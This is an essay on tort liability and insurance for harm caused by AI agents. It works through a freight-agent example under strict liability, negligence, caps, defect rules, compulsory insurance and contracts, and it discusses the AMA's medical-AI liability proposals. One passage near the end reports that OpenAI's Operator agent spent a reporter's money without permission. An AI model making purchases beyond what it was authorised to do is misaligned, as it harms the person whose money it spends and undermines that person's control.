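The developer could spend $40,000 a year to build and maintain a fallback that stops the agent whenever a system refuses it access. The freight company could pay someone $30,000 a year to watch the agent at night and cut it off. Each precaution halves the probability of an accident, so the two together reduce it to a quarter.

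| Precautions | Yearly probability | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Fallback only | 1% | $40,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| Monitoring only | 1% | $30,000 | $100,000 | $130,000 |
| Both | 0.5% | $70,000 | $50,000 | $120,000 |

Society does best with both precautions, though only narrowly. Once the freight company monitors, the fallback costs $40,000 and prevents another $50,000 of expected harm. If a rule makes the developer bear only part of that harm, the developer can easily find the fallback not worth its cost.

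Calabresi's best-known shortcut puts the loss on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. Shavell points out that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. In the example, the freight company has the cheaper precaution, but a rule aimed only at monitoring would leave out a worthwhile fallback.

### What companies do under each rule

Assume for now that companies care only about money and know the risks, and that victims always sue, win and collect.

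If one company builds and runs the agent and is strictly liable, it bears every cost in the table above. It takes both precautions because $120,000 is the lowest total.

If the deployer is a separate company and is strictly liable, as an employer is for an employee, it monitors the agent, because spending $30,000 saves it $100,000. It would also gain from paying the developer $40,000 for the fallback. But if it can't verify the developer's claim that the agent stops, it won't pay extra, the developer won't build the fallback, and the total is $130,000. If only the developer is strictly liable, it builds the fallback, nobody monitors, and the total is $140,000.

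If a company is liable only for what it actually knew, as under the hacking laws, it has no financial reason to monitor the agent or pay for the fallback. Without monitoring, it doesn't know about the harm and so isn't liable. Monitoring would cost $30,000 and could give it the knowledge that makes it liable for accidents it fails to stop. The fallback would cost $40,000 and save it nothing. A "should have known" duty, like the one some judges apply to military commanders, gives the company a reason to monitor. It can then expect to pay $200,000 a year if it ignores the agent, but only the $30,000 if it monitors the agent and acts on what it sees.

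A $2 million cap, like a shipowner's, also leads the company to take neither precaution. With no precautions, it expects to pay 2% of $2 million, or $40,000 a year. Monitoring would raise its expected costs to $50,000 ($30,000 plus 1% of $2 million), the fallback to $60,000, and both to $80,000. Monitoring saves the company money only if the cap exceeds $3 million. A single liable company takes both precautions only if the cap exceeds $8 million, because adding the fallback to monitoring costs $40,000 a year and reduces the expected payment by 0.5% of the cap.

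Under a defect rule like the one in the Tesla case, a court would probably find the agent defective without the fallback, since the fallback costs $40,000 and prevents $100,000 of harm. The developer therefore builds the fallback and owes nothing further. If the deployer owes nothing either, it doesn't monitor the agent.

Combining the defect rule with strict liability for the deployer produces both precautions. With the fallback in place, the deployer expects to pay $100,000 a year if it doesn't monitor and $80,000 if it does, including the cost of monitoring. Britain's rules for self-driving cars resemble this combination, because the insurer pays the victim and can then claim from the maker of a defective car.

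Splitting the damages equally would not lead both companies to take precautions. Once one company has taken its precaution, each bears $50,000 of the remaining expected harm. Adding the second precaution would save the other company only $25,000, which is less than either precaution costs. No other fixed split works either, because the developer would have to bear more than 80% of the loss to build the fallback alongside monitoring, and the deployer would have to bear more than 60% to monitor alongside the fallback. A court that wants both precautions should instead hold each company liable for omitting its own.

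If courts apply negligence accurately to both the developer and the deployer, each takes its precaution to avoid liability, and the victim bears any harm that still occurs.

| Rule | Precautions taken | Yearly cost to society | Part the companies bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, one company builds and runs the agent | Both | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Strict liability for a separate deployer | Monitoring; both if it can judge and buy the fallback | $130,000 or $120,000 | All of it |
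| Strict liability for a separate developer | Fallback | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Liability only for actual knowledge | Neither | $200,000 | $0 |
| "Should have known" duty to monitor | Monitoring | $130,000 | $30,000 |
| Strict liability with a $2 million cap | Neither | $200,000 | $40,000 |
| Defect rule alone | Fallback | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Defect rule plus strictly liable deployer | Both | $120,000 | $120,000 |
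| Damages split equally | One or the other | $130,000 or $140,000 | All of it |
| Negligence for both companies | Both | $120,000 | $70,000 |

The results depend on the invented figures, and some rules work better than others when the figures change. If the fallback cost $60,000, monitoring alone would give society the lowest total cost, $130,000. A strictly liable company that ran its own agent would work this out itself. A court in a defect case might look only at the product, see that a $60,000 fallback prevents $100,000 of harm, and require it, raising the total to $140,000. As Shavell observes, a court applying strict liability needs to know only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also know how much care the company took and how much was best.

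Courts also struggle to include behaviour they can't observe in a standard of care. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the mirror. An AI equivalent is how closely the night clerk reads the alerts. A company may satisfy a negligence rule that requires a clerk even if the clerk is careless, but under strict liability it still pays for the harm the clerk's inattention causes.

### Agents that cost more than they are worth

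Now suppose that running the agent overnight is worth $100,000 a year to the freight company. Under negligence, or a defect rule combined with a duty to monitor, the companies spend a total of $70,000 a year on both precautions. They run the agent because they still gain $30,000. But victims bear another $50,000 of expected harm, which brings the full cost to $120,000. Society therefore loses $20,000 a year even though the companies take both precautions.

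Shavell compared the incentives under the two rules in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). In a later survey, he credits that article with showing that negligence can secure the right level of care but leaves too much of the risky activity. Strict liability makes the companies bear the whole $120,000, so they leave the agent off at night. Hawthorne raises the same concern in a law firm article, *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, and asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

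In theory, a court could decide how many nights the agent ought to run and treat any nights beyond that as careless. Shavell doubts that courts could work out the right number, or even how many nights the agent actually ran. This weakness matters more for software than for lorries, because a company can double the activity by starting more copies, without hiring another driver.

Strict liability can make victims careless. If the warehouse always recovers its full loss, it has no financial reason to replace a default password. Reducing its damages when it has been careless restores that reason. Shavell shows that no ordinary liability rule can control both sides' activity perfectly, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity it matters more to control. For AI agents, the deployer's activity usually matters more, because society gains little from discouraging people from owning warehouses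 or bank accounts.

### Companies that cannot pay or cannot be found

A deployer with only $2 million behaves as if its liability were capped at $2 million, since nobody can collect more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such a person is judgment-proof, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages owed. He takes too little care and takes up risky activities he would avoid if he had to pay in full.

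This problem is smaller under negligence than under strict liability. If the freight company has $2 million and the agent has no fallback, monitoring under strict liability cuts the company's expected payment from $40,000 to $20,000, which saves less than the $30,000 that monitoring costs. Under negligence, monitoring cuts the expected payment from $40,000 to nothing, so the company monitors. The company needs more than $3 million of assets before strict liability alone gives it enough reason to monitor, but only $1.5 million under negligence. Strict liability without insurance could therefore lead small deployers to take less care than the negligence rule it replaces.

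*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from those whom victims never sue. A poor bakery can still repay a small loss, such as the café's $9,000, but a deployer that nobody can identify escapes claims of any size. Punitive damages can make up for cases in which victims never identify the deployer, but not for a defendant's inability to pay.

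The better remedy for untraceable deployers is to record their identities beforehand. Arbel and colleagues compare tying an agent's actions to a human with the identity checks that banks must make on their customers. A cloud company could make similar checks before renting a server to someone who wants to run agents, though it could not control agents running on a private computer.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers two requirements for deployers who can't pay for the harm they cause. The first would let only companies with enough assets run risky agents, but it would also exclude poor companies whose use of them is worthwhile. In the example, a minimum of more than $8 million would secure both precautions but keep out almost every bakery and small haulier. The second, compulsory insurance, would exclude fewer of them because the bakery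 would need only enough money for the premium.

### What insurance can and cannot check

Small companies won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell explains that if a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, seven-tenths of the premium goes toward losses he would never have had to pay. That is a good reason to require insurance by law.

Whether insurance makes agents safer depends on what insurers can check. Suppose the agent has its fallback and the freight company insures the whole $10 million loss. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, a fair premium is $100,000 without monitoring and $50,000 with it. If the insurer can check that the company monitors the agent, the $50,000 discount more than pays for a $30,000 night clerk to do it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, and the company has no financial reason to hire the clerk.

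Shavell notes that insurers can generally check equipment more easily than behaviour. They can see a safety device, but not how well a power company trains its operators. An insurer could test a copy of the AI agent to see whether it stops when a system refuses it access. The insurer would find it harder to check whether the night clerk was awake, though it could require the company to send test alerts at random hours and record how long someone takes to respond.

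It could also leave part of each loss with the freight company. That part would have to exceed $6 million of the $10 million to make monitoring worthwhile, since halving a 1% risk of paying $6 million saves exactly $30,000. A small company could not pay that much, so insurers would probably need to inspect.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends that insurers tie premiums to safety standards and certification, and that governments require insurance for some uses of AI. It also says that premiums are hard to set because accidents caused by incompetence may become rarer as AI improves, while accidents caused by capable systems pursuing the wrong goals may become more severe. An insurer that relied on past claims could therefore charge too little for the most dangerous agents.

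Some insurers may prefer to exclude AI altogether. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, began offering insurers optional exclusions for generative AI. A bakery with an ordinary business policy could therefore have no cover for an agent it bought later. An uninsured company with plenty of money still has a strong reason to be careful, but its victims cannot claim from an insurer if it goes bankrupt.

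### Harm too large for any insurer

If an AI system disabled critical infrastructure, damages could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which may be more than insurers can cover. A developer worth $50 billion would treat a $500 billion disaster as a $50 billion one because it can't lose more than it owns. A poor motorist does the same on a smaller scale. Compulsory insurance can't correct this if insurers don't sell enough coverage.

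Weil and colleagues propose expanding punitive damages, and Gabriel Weil has argued elsewhere for attaching them to smaller accidents that reveal a risk of disaster, so that developers pay for that risk in advance. Suppose a flaw in training causes a $10 million break-in in 2% of years and a $100 billion disaster once in 100,000 years. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million a year, but the disaster would bankrupt the developer, which would never pay most of the damages. If a court added $50 million to the damages for each break-in, the developer would pay an average of $1 million more a year and would have a reason to remove the flaw.

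The proposal is the most direct answer to a serious problem, but it depends on the probability of a disaster, which nobody can measure. If the probability is one in a million per year, the right amount to add to damages is $5 million, and if it is one in 10,000, the amount is $500 million. The proposal also works only if smaller accidents come first, because a flaw that caused a disaster without any earlier break-ins would not reach a court in time. The Hugging Face attack did come before any such disaster, and a judge could reasonably treat it as evidence about worse accidents, but existing law usually reserves punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct.

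Congress dealt with uninsurable nuclear accidents differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of a large nuclear reactor must buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, every such operator contributes to a common pool, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and the pool provide about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider how to handle any further losses. If a release of radiation is serious enough, operators give up most of their defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness.

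The cap is a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the worst accidents they could cause. The pool partly makes up for this by giving each operator a reason to worry about safety at its competitors' plants. A similar pool could suit the few developers that train the most powerful models, who know far more about each other's risks than an outside insurer does, but it would be a poor fit for deployers such as bakeries. Reactors are also easier to supervise than software, since they stay in one place and need a licence and regular inspections. Without equivalent supervision, a cap on AI developers' liability would weaken their incentive to be careful.

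### Contracts that move the loss

A liability rule determines whom the victim can sue, but the companies may agree that someone else will bear the cost. If the freight company promises to reimburse the developer for every claim, the defect rule no longer gives the developer a reason to build the fallback. Large companies that understand the risk may still get the fallback built, because the freight company would pay for it rather than bear the extra losses. The promise is a problem when the customer can't judge the agent, has no bargaining power, or doesn't have the money to reimburse the developer.

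American hospitals are now having this argument. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, described "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who controls agents and who is responsible for them. Anderson said that in most states the healthcare provider is liable when a tool harms a patient, and that hospitals fear agents could leave protected systems and expose patients' records. He cited Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance, as a sign of change.

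Contracts often shift losses towards the clinician. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article, criticises contract terms that put the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. Vendors may also resist broad indemnities (promises to cover the customer's losses), according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

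A contract can affect a victim who never signed it. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death after the use of a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. An AI developer could try the same by including a term that leaves every final decision to the deployer, even if the agent makes those decisions when none of the deployer's staff can be reached.

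The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, has responded with a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework challenges vendors' indemnity clauses. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that doctors can't be the patient's only protection against a tool when others control much of how it is built and used. The AMA wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and reduce the risk, which is close to Calabresi's shortcut.

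In November the AMA asked legislators to protect doctors from liability when an AI product used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Under its proposal, hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for its harmful errors.

The AMA is protecting its members, but its case is sound where a doctor can't check the agent's inputs or refuse to use it. A complete shield from liability would go too far, because a doctor who can spot an obvious error should still have a reason to look for it. In the freight example, making the developer liable and the deployer immune leads to the $140,000 result, where the agent has a fallback but nobody monitors it. The AMA's demand for performance data is probably its most useful, since a hospital that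 can compare agents can also pay for the safer one.

### Why companies may avoid keeping logs

A strictly liable company can still gain by leaving no evidence of what its agent did, although it no longer gains by not knowing. Suppose victims trace an accident to its source only 30% of the time if the company keeps no logs, and every time if it monitors the agent and stores the records. The company's expected annual costs are $60,000 with no precautions and no logs, $70,000 with the fallback alone and no logs, and $120,000 with both precautions and full logs. It therefore takes no precautions and keeps no logs.

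Honest companies have other reasons to keep logs, such as finding faults and defending themselves against false claims. A legislature can strengthen the incentive by requiring logs and letting courts presume that the agent caused the damage if the company destroyed or never kept them. An insurer could also refuse to pay claims without logs. The rule should specify how long companies keep them, because permanent records of everything an agent reads would create a privacy risk.

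### Evidence from other industries

The arithmetic shows what a company that cares only about money would do, but real companies also respond to regulators, customers and their staff's consciences. The evidence that liability changes their behaviour is reasonably good, although it rarely separates the effect of liability from that of other influences.

As the theory predicts, tanker spills in American waters fell sharply after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made owners pay more for them. But the Act also phased in double hulls and required companies to plan for spills. Large spills were already becoming rarer worldwide, falling from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than ten a year in the 1980s, according to ITOPF, the tanker owners' pollution organisation. Liability may well have helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much.

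Road accidents offer a closer test, because American states changed their rules at different times. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states from 1970 to 1998 and found that deaths rose where no-fault laws reduced drivers' liability, and that insurance made drivers less careful. Other researchers have found that no-fault laws had no such effect. Drivers also have a reason to be careful that a software company lacks, because they could die in the crash.

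Companies can also respond to liability by making sure they have too few assets to pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that efforts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. An AI company could do the same more cheaply by putting each risky agent in a separate subsidiary, which is another reason to require insurance.

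In the best-known study of liability and innovation, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore examined a large sample of American manufacturers in 1993. Higher expected liability costs were associated with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, and with less of both at very high levels. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. Because the study covered manufacturers in an earlier period, the results don't show what level would be too high for AI, but they are evidence against the claim that any liability stifles innovation.

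Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found clearer harm in the market for medical implants. In the early 1990s, lawsuits over failed implants made large chemical companies fear liability for products containing their plastics. They earned little from implants and had much to lose, so several stopped supplying implant makers, and patenting of new implants fell substantially. A general-purpose AI developer also sells one component for thousands of uses, some of which bring in very little money and carry a large risk. Unlike the chemical companies, it designs the component's behaviour, so it can often make the product safer while continuing to supply the customer.

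### The case for going easier on developers

The implant makers' experience supports a wider argument against making developers pay for everything. A developer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge them all the same price. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has built the fallback, and half its customers monitor their agents. Each careful customer costs it $50,000 in expected damages and each careless one $100,000, so it adds $75,000 to everyone's price. The careful customers spend $30,000 on monitoring and get no discount for it, so they have a reason to stop monitoring.

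Strict liability can also prevent worthwhile uses, because companies pay for all the harm but rarely receive all the benefit. Suppose the overnight agent is worth $100,000 to the freight company, and its faster deliveries are worth another $50,000 to shops that don't pay for them. The total benefit is $150,000 and the total cost is $120,000, but the freight company would bear the full cost and receive only $100,000, so it switches the agent off. The negligence rule gives a better result here, but only if the benefit to the shops exceeds $20,000, the gap between the agent's full cost and its value to the freight company. Even then, the warehouse isn't compensated for the food the agent ruined.

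Developers may also be unable to prevent every accident without unreasonable expense. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, gives the example of OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards against irreversible purchases. Haykel infers that agents may cause harm even when their design is not grossly negligent. Heavy liability could drive responsible developers out of some markets, leaving customers with free models from developers abroad whom victims cannot sue.

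Haykel sets out two alternatives to ordinary liability. One gives developers immunity if they accept outside audits and disclose how their systems work. The other pays victims from a no-fault fund. In the freight example, an auditor could require the fallback, though a developer with immunity would have little reason to fix anything the auditor missed. A fund could pay for the frozen food, but if every deployer paid the same fixed contribution, none would save money by monitoring.

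The best version of the argument therefore supports narrowing developer liability rather than removing it. A developer that built the fallback, passed regular audits and reported every serious accident could be protected from claims about how customers supervise their agents. It would lose that protection if it hid an accident or left a fault that it could fix cheaply. An insured deployer would still pay the victim, so the warehouse would not bear the cost of encouraging innovation.
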